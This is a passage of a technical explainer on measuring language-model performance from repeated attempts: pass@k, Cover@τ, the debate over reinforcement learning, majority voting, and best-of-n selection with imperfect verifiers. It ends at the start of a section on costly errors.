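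Guessing can greatly inflate pass@k when there are few possible answers. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time, so a pass@10 of 94% on such a test is no evidence of knowledge. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. One random guess is right 0.1% of the time, but 1,024 guesses include the right answer 64% of the time. A model's guesses aren't uniform, so these figures are only a baseline, but a pass@k score is weak evidence of ability unless it is well above what random guessing would score with the same k.

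Even without guessing, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, such as two errors that cancel out. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that reached the expected answer on GSM8K. The reasoning was valid in all 30 from the easiest problems and in 11 of 15 from problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. Three of the four invalid solutions in that harder group came from the problem with the wrong answer key. This is good evidence that rare successes on school mathematics mostly come from valid reasoning, but the hardest group contained only five problems.

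Luck explains very little of a model's success when the answer is a formal proof. Lean checks every step, so it rejects invalid reasoning even if the conclusion is correct. If a model picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of writing one particular 20-token proof would be 1 in 10^100. Even if there were billions of valid proofs, 10,000 random attempts would almost certainly all fail. One accepted proof in 10,000 attempts therefore shows that the model is far more likely to write a valid proof than random guessing would be. This doesn't rule out a separate objection, that the model could have memorized the proof from its training data.

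Whether a rare success counts as ability depends on how the model is used. One success in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so another 10,000 attempts may not produce a second. A mathematician with a proof checker and enough computing power may need only a single proof. But for someone who asks once and has to trust the answer, a model with this success rate can't do the task. A claim of ability should therefore state the number of attempts and how the successful one would be found.

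### Cover@τ

In *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (2025), Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues propose a score that makes the required success rate explicit. Cover@τ (tau) is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the four-problem benchmark, Cover@0.2 is 75%, because A, B and C all have success rates of at least 0.2. Cover@0.5 is 25%, and Cover@0.95 is zero.

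Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). A problem with success rate p is solved at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the area under the weight curve from 0 to p. The problem therefore adds to pass@k at every threshold up to p. When k is 1, all thresholds count equally and the average is pass@1. When k is 10, thresholds below 0.2 carry 89% of the weight. When k is 256, those below 0.01 carry 92%, so pass@k mostly measures whether a model ever solves a problem.

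The group's main example is a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers in the test set. The model without extra training reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts. On a harder version of these questions, it beat several models with extra training on pass@k at large k and on Cover@τ for τ below 0.01, but its Cover@τ score dropped sharply at a τ of just 0.025.

The threshold can also change how the trained models rank. On a set of integration problems, a model trained with GRPO had a slightly higher pass@1 than one trained with KL-Cov, 59.66% against 58.55%. But on Cover@0.8, the KL-Cov model scored higher, 56.33% against 48.67%.

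Cover@τ deals well with unreliable successes but only partly with guessing. A random guesser on four-option questions has a success rate of 0.25, so its Cover@0.2 is 100%. The threshold has to be well above the guessing rate, and even then the score does not measure whether the reasoning is sound. A high threshold also excludes rare correct formal proofs, which would be useful because a proof checker can identify them. Reporting Cover@τ at every threshold avoids the need to pick one, but measuring it at low thresholds takes as many attempts as measuring pass@k at large k.

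### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The biggest argument about rare successes is over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training method behind many reasoning models, enables a model to solve problems that it could not solve before. In this training, the model attempts problems, software checks the final answers, and each update makes the successful attempts more likely. The trained model nearly always has a higher pass@1 than the base model, which is the model before this training.

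Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested base models and versions of them trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

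Such a reversal can happen even when both scores are accurate. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark. After training, it has an 80% chance of solving half of them and no chance of solving the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 40%, while its pass@100 drops from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. On one set of competition problems, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve.

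To check whether the models were guessing, they read every solution that had reached the right answer on GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Their programming results showed the same reversal, and it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the AIME check is too small to settle much by itself.

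Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how this narrowing could happen. GRPO typically makes eight attempts at a problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the group's average. If all eight fail, none differs from the average, so the problem contributes almost nothing to the update. At a success rate of 1%, all eight fail 92.3% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer before training reinforces it. The losses should therefore fall mainly on problems with success rates between about 0.2% and 10%, and Zhou found this pattern in three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the model close to its original behavior on such problems improved both pass@1 and coverage compared with ordinary GRPO. These results support Yue and colleagues' observation, but also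 suggest that the narrowing is partly due to the training recipe.

#### Replies

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers with bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

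The result depends on an 8-billion-parameter model that judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand, but at large k a few wrong judgments can decide whether a problem counts as solved. They also prove that GRPO favors valid reasoning on average if valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. The proof assumes large groups that contain both successes and failures, so it hardly applies to the rarely solved problems in Zhou's account, where most groups contain only failures.

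Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a different reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that pass@k falls at large k but deny that this shows a lack of new abilities. They point out that a problem with one success in eight attempts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 100%, so more training on it cannot raise that score but can still make the model's attempts less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, their model's pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

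They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. The model learned to solve some of these during training, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. This is limited evidence of new abilities, because a problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Another 256 attempts by the base model would also have solved some of these problems. Claims that a trained model has permanently lost the ability to solve a problem are uncertain for the same reason. A more convincing result came from updating the model only on problems with no successes so far, which raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

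Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a larger gain by also training models on a teacher's worked solutions. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while their method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. In each of three rounds, the method selected 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, trained the model on the teacher's solutions to them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Despite the paper's title, the new solutions may have come from the teacher rather than from reinforcement learning, which would agree with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

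Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the models, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning whose scores were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final outputs rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of the model's behavior. The 13 features may also have existed in the base model but been too weak to detect early in training.

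There is fairly strong evidence that ordinary training of this kind often fails to raise pass@k at large k and can lower it. The evidence that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model anything new is much weaker, especially since the largest model in these pass@k comparisons had 32 billion parameters. The cause of the reversal may not matter to someone choosing between two such models. The trained model is usually better for a single answer, while the base model can be better for a search with hundreds of attempts and a reliable way to check them.

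## Majority voting and the most common answer

When there is no reliable way to check a model's attempts, a user can still choose among them by taking the most common answer. Majority voting has four steps:

1. Sample n independent attempts at the problem, with a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each one, for example by taking whatever follows "The answer is".
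3. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as 0.5 and 1/2, and count the votes for each group.
4. Return the answer with the most votes, using a fixed rule to break ties.

The tie rule matters most when n is small. With two attempts and random tie-breaking, voting is exactly as accurate as a single attempt, because the two answers either agree or one is picked at random. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), 7.5% of votes on AIME questions ended in a tie, compared with 0.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The study broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered option, which can favor small numbers on the AIME, but breaking them at random barely changed its results.

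An evaluator also has to decide how to treat attempts that contain no readable answer. Suppose one attempt out of three is correct and the other two break off before reaching an answer. The correct answer wins if the evaluator discards those two, but loses by two votes to one if "no answer" counts as an answer.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested voting on four language models from 2022 or earlier, sampling 40 attempts per question and averaging the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, voting raised accuracy from 4.1% to 7.3% for Google's UL2-20B, from 17.1% to 27.7% for LaMDA-137B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Gains on commonsense questions were mostly smaller. PaLM-540B went from 85.2% to 88.7% on a set of school science questions. Five or ten attempts usually produced most of the improvement.

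These gains are relative to a single greedy answer, which can score higher than a typical sampled answer. On one set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 19.7% with one ordinary sample. The improvement over a typical sampled answer can therefore be larger than the published gain.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% with weighted votes and 74.4% with equal votes. The model had assigned nearly the same probability per token to all its solutions, so the weights barely differed between right and wrong solutions, and an answer's frequency was a much better sign that it was correct.

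### Where the vote converges

Let q(a) be the probability that one attempt gives the answer a, and let m be the model's most common answer, so that q(m) is greater than q(a) for every other a. Each new attempt adds one vote to m's lead over a particular rival with probability q(m), takes one away with probability q(a), and otherwise leaves the lead unchanged. On average the lead grows by d = q(m) − q(a) per attempt, which is positive. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives

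P(the rival ties with or beats m after n attempts) ≤ exp(−n d²/2).

This bound shrinks to zero as n grows. A model with a maximum output length can give only finitely many answers, so the sum of the bounds over all other answers also shrinks to zero. The probability that the vote returns m therefore approaches 1, and accuracy on the problem approaches 100% if m is correct and zero if it is wrong. Average accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct.

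Because d is squared in the bound, an answer with one-tenth the lead can need about a hundred times as many attempts to win the vote reliably.

Problems B and C from the invented benchmark show both outcomes. On B, most attempts fail, but the correct answer (40%) is more common than any of the six wrong ones (10% each). On C, one wrong answer (60%) is more common than the correct one (20%). The figures in the table are based on random tie-breaking.

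| Attempts | Vote correct on B | Vote correct on C | At least one correct attempt on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 11.6% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 89.3% |
| 50 | over 99% | under 0.1% | almost 100% |

On C, the same extra attempts that make a correct answer almost certain to appear also make it almost certain to lose.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

B would be lost if the rule required an absolute majority (more than half of all votes) instead of a plurality (more votes than any other answer).

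The difference matters when people justify voting with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each member independently has the same chance p of choosing correctly, and p is above one half, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, a larger group does worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes later versions with more suitable premises, and how people use them to argue that democracies tend to decide well.

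The theorem applies directly to repeated attempts at one yes-or-no question, since the attempts are independent and share the same p. It does not apply to the average over a benchmark, because a model that is right 65% of the time overall may be right less than half the time on some questions, and more votes make it worse on those. When a question has more than two possible answers, a success rate above one half is still enough for voting to work in the long run, but not necessary. The correct answer only has to be more common than each wrong one.

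Bay and Yearick measured how much this matters on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. They used public records of 256 attempts at each problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct on 45%. More than half of the correct majority-vote answers therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong.

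### Votes stop improving while coverage rises

On the same 500 problems, about 27% of attempts were correct. Coverage reached 88% after 256 attempts. Voting reached 45% after about 64 attempts and barely changed after that. Answers to a typical problem were about as spread out as if they had been split equally among thirteen options, so the most common answer usually emerged early.

The gap was smaller on easier problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 77% of GSM8K problems on an average attempt. With up to 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage reached 100% and voting leveled off at 87%. On about an eighth of the problems, the model could produce the correct answer, but its most common answer was wrong. This is also why voting gained so little from extra attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*.

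With fewer attempts, a vote more often fails because no attempt is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sampled nine attempts at each MATH-500 problem from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of problems, made up of 6.6% where at least one attempt was correct and 21.8% where none was. On that 21.8%, even a perfect verifier could not have picked a correct answer.

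### Accuracy can rise and then fall

When n is small, voting accuracy can be higher than the limit it approaches as n grows, which Bay and Yearick call a ceiling. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024; not the Codex group) asked GPT-3.5 the same multiple-choice questions up to 1,000 times. On several benchmarks, voting accuracy rose with the number of calls and then fell.

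They attribute this to a mix of easy questions, where the most common answer is correct, and hard ones, where it is wrong. On one hard fact-checking question, for example, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. More votes improve accuracy on easy questions and reduce it on hard ones. If the gains come faster than the losses, overall accuracy rises and then falls.

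For questions with two possible answers, the condition can be worked out exactly. Suppose a share α of the questions is easy, with success rate p₁ above one half, and the rest are hard, with success rate p₂ below one half. Going from n votes to n + 2, where n is odd, changes overall accuracy in proportion to

α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]^M − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]^M

where M = (n + 1)/2. The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. As M grows, both terms shrink, but the one whose success rate is closer to one half shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if the hard questions are closer to even odds than the easy ones, and there are enough easy questions for the first few extra votes to help.

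Suppose 70% of questions have a success rate of 0.85 and the other 30% have a success rate of 0.4. A single attempt is right 71.5% of the time. Accuracy peaks at 77.8% with seven votes, then declines toward 70%, so a very large vote is slightly worse than a single attempt. Chen, Davis and colleagues used a formula of this kind to predict the best number of calls on artificial datasets, and the prediction matched the observed optimum every time.

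Even when voting raises the average, it can make the model less accurate on most problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 attempts at each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because the losses were generally smaller than the gains. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose only 10 points, while one that it gets right 40% of the time can gain up to 60.

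### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Ideally, a system would vote only on problems where voting helps. Using the answer key to pick the best number of votes for each question would have raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 48.6%, although this figure is somewhat too high because the same attempts were used to pick the number and to measure the accuracy. Without the key, Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer if at least three-quarters of the first eight attempts agreed, and holding a 64-attempt vote otherwise. This gave almost the same accuracy as always using 64 attempts, with 37% fewer attempts, but it did not avoid the harmful votes.

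Agreement was a poor guide because these models often agreed on wrong answers. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B's only 28.6%. Wang and colleagues had found that agreement and accuracy were strongly related on GSM8K and suggested using agreement as a measure of confidence, but the relationship can be much weaker on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts at a GPQA question agreed, the answer they agreed on was wrong 48% of the time.

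In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) notes that the GPT-4.1 data came from runs that students on a graduate course submitted separately, without a record of the exact model version, so the 48% is a rough figure. Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. It used eight attempts at each problem in five benchmarks from two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 38% to 51%.

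This makes errors harder to outvote, but reasoning also makes them rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Across eight models tested on MATH-500, voting over eight attempts instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models started with fewer errors, so voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

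Voting can't fix a mistake that a model repeats on every attempt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, found that leading models gave the same answer on all five attempts for 89% to 97% of questions. The study also compared the first attempt with a five-way vote on 1,037 questions. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. For a small reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, it corrected 98 wrong answers and made 58 right answers wrong.

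### Estimating the accuracy of a vote

A record of which attempts were correct is enough to estimate pass@k, but not voting accuracy. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of 20 attempts, eight correct, from which an evaluator draws nine at random and takes the most common answer. If all 12 wrong attempts give the same answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they all give different answers, it is right 97.8% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to save the answers themselves, or at least how many attempts gave each one.

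Much like the subset formula for pass@k, the unbiased estimate uses those counts to average the result of the vote over every possible set of n attempts from the saved pool. A two-way tie that includes the correct answer counts as half a success. Gui and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates this average without listing every set. If the pool contains exactly n attempts, there is only one set, so the estimate for each problem is the result of a single vote.

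### Answers that a vote cannot count

Essays and long programs rarely match each other exactly, so each attempt gets one vote, and breaking the tie at random gives the same accuracy as a single attempt. For code, a system can instead run the programs on the same inputs and vote on their outputs. This requires suitable inputs, and a wrong output can still win if many programs share the same bug.

Majority voting can also fail when a problem has several valid answers, because correct attempts are split among them and a common wrong answer can get more votes than any valid one. Suppose 60% of attempts are correct, divided evenly among four valid answers, and the other 40% all give the same wrong answer. Each valid answer gets about 15% of the votes, so with enough attempts the wrong answer almost always wins, even though a single attempt would be right 60% of the time.

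Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, found this pattern in causal reasoning. One type of question gives a diagram of which variables affect which and asks for a set of variables to control for when estimating the effect of one on another. Several sets are often valid. An invalid answer got the most votes in 226 (39%) of the 576 groups of attempts that each contained at least one valid answer.

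They compared voting with a program that checks each attempt against the rules of causal inference. With one of their models, voting reached 32.5% and did not improve between 16 and 32 attempts. The checker's accuracy rose from 20.6% with one attempt to 57.9% with 32. The test favored the checker, which had the correct diagram and applied the same rule as the grader, but the result shows that in many cases where voting failed, at least one attempt had a usable answer.

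Vaidya and colleagues also tried looser matching, picking the set of variables that overlapped most with the others, but across eight models this changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +2.7 points compared with an ordinary vote. Other systems group answers by meaning or use a language model to pick the most consistent one. These methods can make voting possible for free text, but they still favor the most common answer even when a less common one is correct.

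### What a consensus score measures

A consensus score measures the accuracy of a system that someone could use in practice, because majority voting, unlike pass@k, doesn't need an answer key to choose among the attempts. Making n attempts per question takes about n times as much compute as making one, although the attempts can run at the same time.

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, measured this trade-off for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, using a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. Accuracy rose from 98% with one attempt to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the original cost. Loo considers this wasteful, and for most uses it would be. But the error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, which could justify the cost where a mistake has serious consequences.

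Reports should give the number of votes with a majority-vote score and shouldn't present that score as pass@1. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, the 45% is the score of a system that makes at least 64 attempts per problem. Someone who asks the model once can expect a correct answer about 27% of the time.

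## Best-of-n and the need for a verifier

A further-trained version of Codex made 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, OpenAI's 2021 programming benchmark. It solved 77.5% of the problems when the best attempt was chosen using the grader's hidden tests, but only 44.5% when the attempt was chosen using the model's own probabilities. A user without those tests could reach only 44.5%, not much better than the 37.7% from a single attempt.

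Chen and colleagues found that ranking attempts by total log-probability, instead of the average per token, could be slightly worse than picking one at random. Every extra token lowers the total, so ranking by it favors short programs.

Many users have a few tests of their own. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on APPS, a set of programming problems whose descriptions include three example inputs with their correct outputs. On the introductory problems, one attempt succeeded 4.14% of the time. When they made 1,000 attempts and picked one that passed the three examples, the score was 22.78%, while pass@1000 was 25.02%. Checking against the three examples therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the gain possible with 1,000 attempts.

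### When pass@k describes usable ability

Pass@k measures what someone can get out of k attempts if four conditions hold:

1. A verifier exists when the model is in use.
2. The verifier rarely accepts wrong attempts.
3. The user can afford k attempts and the checks on them.
4. The user can check an attempt before it does harm.

A proof written for the Lean proof checker comes close to meeting all four. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as oracle verifiers, because a proof that passes is correct. If the checker fails to confirm a valid proof, for example because it runs out of time, the user can generate another. A failed proof harms nobody, so the main limit is the cost of computing. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the original question. A person still has to check this, because Lean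 only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement.

Code with the user's own tests meets the first condition and usually the third, since most tests run in seconds, although somebody has to write them. The second is the weak point. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss edge cases and that accurate verifiers are rare in practice. The fourth condition depends on where the program runs. Chen and colleagues ran Codex's programs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, because a faulty or malicious program could do damage during testing.

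A medical answer usually fails the first condition. Suppose a patient asks whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the model answers yes on some attempts and no on others. Its pass@10 on this question is close to 100%, but the patient can't tell which answer is right. A pharmacist who knows the answer could tell, but wouldn't need ten attempts from a model. The patient may also discover a mistake only after taking the drugs. The best-case score means more for medical tasks that are easier to check, such as calculating a dose from body weight.

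The fourth condition fails for an agent that sends email, because each attempt sends a message. An evaluator can reset a simulated mailbox after every attempt and count the task as solved if one in ten succeeds, but a real customer could receive the wrong price list nine times before getting the right one. The user can avoid this by having the agent write drafts and approving one before it goes out. Best-of-n then works on the drafts, but the user has to read them, which may take longer than writing the email. This works less well for a task that depends on replies, since the agent has to send something before it can continue.

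The conditions can be met to different degrees, and the second is the hardest to judge by intuition. How rarely a verifier must accept wrong attempts depends on how often the model is right.

### A few submissions from many attempts

In programming contests, competitors can test a program on the examples in the problem description and submit more than once, with a penalty for each wrong submission. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) defined a score for this situation in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, which describes DeepMind's system for solving contest problems. The score, n@k, is the percentage of problems solved when the system makes k attempts and submits n of them to the hidden tests. It is the same as best-of-k when n = 1 and pass@k when n = k.

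The AlphaCode paper mostly reported 10@k. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem and discarded those that failed the problem's example tests, which removed about 99% but could still leave thousands. A second model then wrote new test inputs, without the correct outputs. AlphaCode ran the surviving programs on these inputs and grouped those that behaved identically. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, which is a kind of vote on behavior.

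With a million attempts per problem, the best version solved 34.2% of the validation problems within ten submissions. For a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, grouping raised the 10@k score from 24.2% to 28.4%. When ten programs were submitted without filtering, the score stayed flat however many programs the model wrote. Even with filtering and grouping, the score was still far below pass@k.

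In simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants with at most ten submissions per problem, and used 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit, its rank improved to the top 48.8%, but it used 28.8 submissions per solved problem. The 10@k score therefore describes what a contestant could do in practice, while pass@k at a million attempts assumes a million submissions.

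*A short comment on AlphaCode* objects that the system's success depends entirely on having specific inputs and outputs to filter with. The objection is fair and limits what the score means, because a programmer who only describes a task in words would have to write some examples to get the same benefit.

Li, Choi and colleagues also checked how often benchmark tests accept wrong programs. For each of three benchmarks, they took 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. They found that 30% of the HumanEval programs and 60% of the APPS programs were wrong. These rates come from a different model, so they can't be used to correct the Codex scores exactly, but Codex probably never solved some of the problems counted in its 77.5% and 25.02%.

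### The limit set by wrong attempts that pass

Iyengar derives an exact formula for the success of best-of-n with an imperfect verifier. Let t be the true positive rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and let f be the false positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. For a problem with success rate p, define

a = t × p

s = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s is the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt, whether or not it is correct. The user makes N attempts and picks one at random from those the verifier accepts. If it accepts none, the user has no answer, which counts as a failure.

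Since the attempts are independent and follow the same probabilities, picking an accepted attempt at random succeeds exactly as often as taking the first accepted one. The probability that attempt number i is the first accepted one and is also correct is (1 − s)^(i − 1) × a, which means i − 1 rejections followed by the acceptance of a correct attempt. Adding these up for i from 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

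(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Their product therefore approaches a/s but never exceeds it.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, then a = 0.19 and s = 0.27, and the ceiling is about 70%. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, then a = 0.0095 and s = 0.1085, and the ceiling is 8.8%.

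| Attempts | p = 0.2: coverage | p = 0.2: best-of-n | p = 0.01: coverage | p = 0.01: best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 1% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 55.8% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 67.3% | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 70.4% | 63.4% | 8.8% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 70.4% | 99.3% | 8.8% |

The ceiling is so low on the harder problem because nearly all attempts are wrong. Of 1,000 attempts, ten are correct, and the verifier accepts nine or ten of them, along with 99 of the 990 wrong ones. After 500 attempts, at least one is almost certainly correct, but a user choosing among the accepted attempts will pick a wrong one more than nine times out of ten.

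Accepting every correct attempt would raise this ceiling only from 8.8% to 9.2%. Raising it to 90% would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%, meaning that the verifier accepts about one in a thousand wrong attempts. Rejecting correct attempts mostly increases the number of attempts needed, while accepting wrong ones lowers accuracy. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any problem the model can solve, provided the verifier sometimes accepts a correct attempt.

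By this standard, verifiers that sound strict can be weak. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares coding verifiers of different strengths, including artificial ones built to reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong attempts. Even if the 75% verifier accepts every correct program, its ceiling on a problem with a 20% success rate is only 50%. The paper's strongest verifier uses all the public and private tests, which are also the final grader, so best-of-n with that verifier is the same as pass@n.

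For a small number of attempts, a good verifier is nearly as useful as a perfect one. Iyengar proves that false positives reduce the chance of success by at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the verifier's false positive rate. With ten attempts and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the reduction is at most one percentage point.

Rejecting correct attempts does the most harm when there is no second try. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt. A language model then judged each fix. Discarding the fixes it scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate to 25.1%, because some of them were correct and there were no other attempts to replace them. A strict threshold became worthwhile when more attempts were available.

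Like the pass@k formula, this one assumes independent attempts and applies to one problem at a time, because the success rate and the verifier's error rates can vary between problems.

### Why a weaker model may never catch up

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a weak model with many attempts can match a strong model with one. They chose HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, because both have extended versions with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the grader. Most models made 200 attempts at each HumanEval task, and all made at least 50 at each MBPP task.

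One of the tasks is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, the correct share, which is the ceiling a/s, was lower than GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt, so these models could not match one GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts.

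Stroebl and colleagues call this a higher false positive rate for weaker models, but they mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In the formula, the false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the verifier accepts. Iyengar calculated that rate from the same HumanEval data and found that it instead rose with model strength, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's rare mistakes tend to be subtle, so the original tests miss a larger share of them.

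Both patterns can hold because a weak model makes many more mistakes. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program also passes, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's.

The false positive rate of a test suite therefore depends on the model being tested, and an evaluator has to measure it again for each new model. If a verifier gives a score, adjusting the threshold can solve the problem, but tests that a program either passes or fails have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's with 16 of the 19 reward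 models. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this happened with only nine.

Much of the effect Stroebl and colleagues found came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than 10% of the accepted programs were wrong. Their claim that false positives create a ceiling holds for any verifier that accepts wrong answers. But the height of the ceiling depends on the tests, and they used two benchmarks of short tasks whose tests have known gaps.

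### How many attempts to make when errors are costly

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice it is often worse, since a program with a hidden bug can do more damage than a message saying that no solution was found. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −C.

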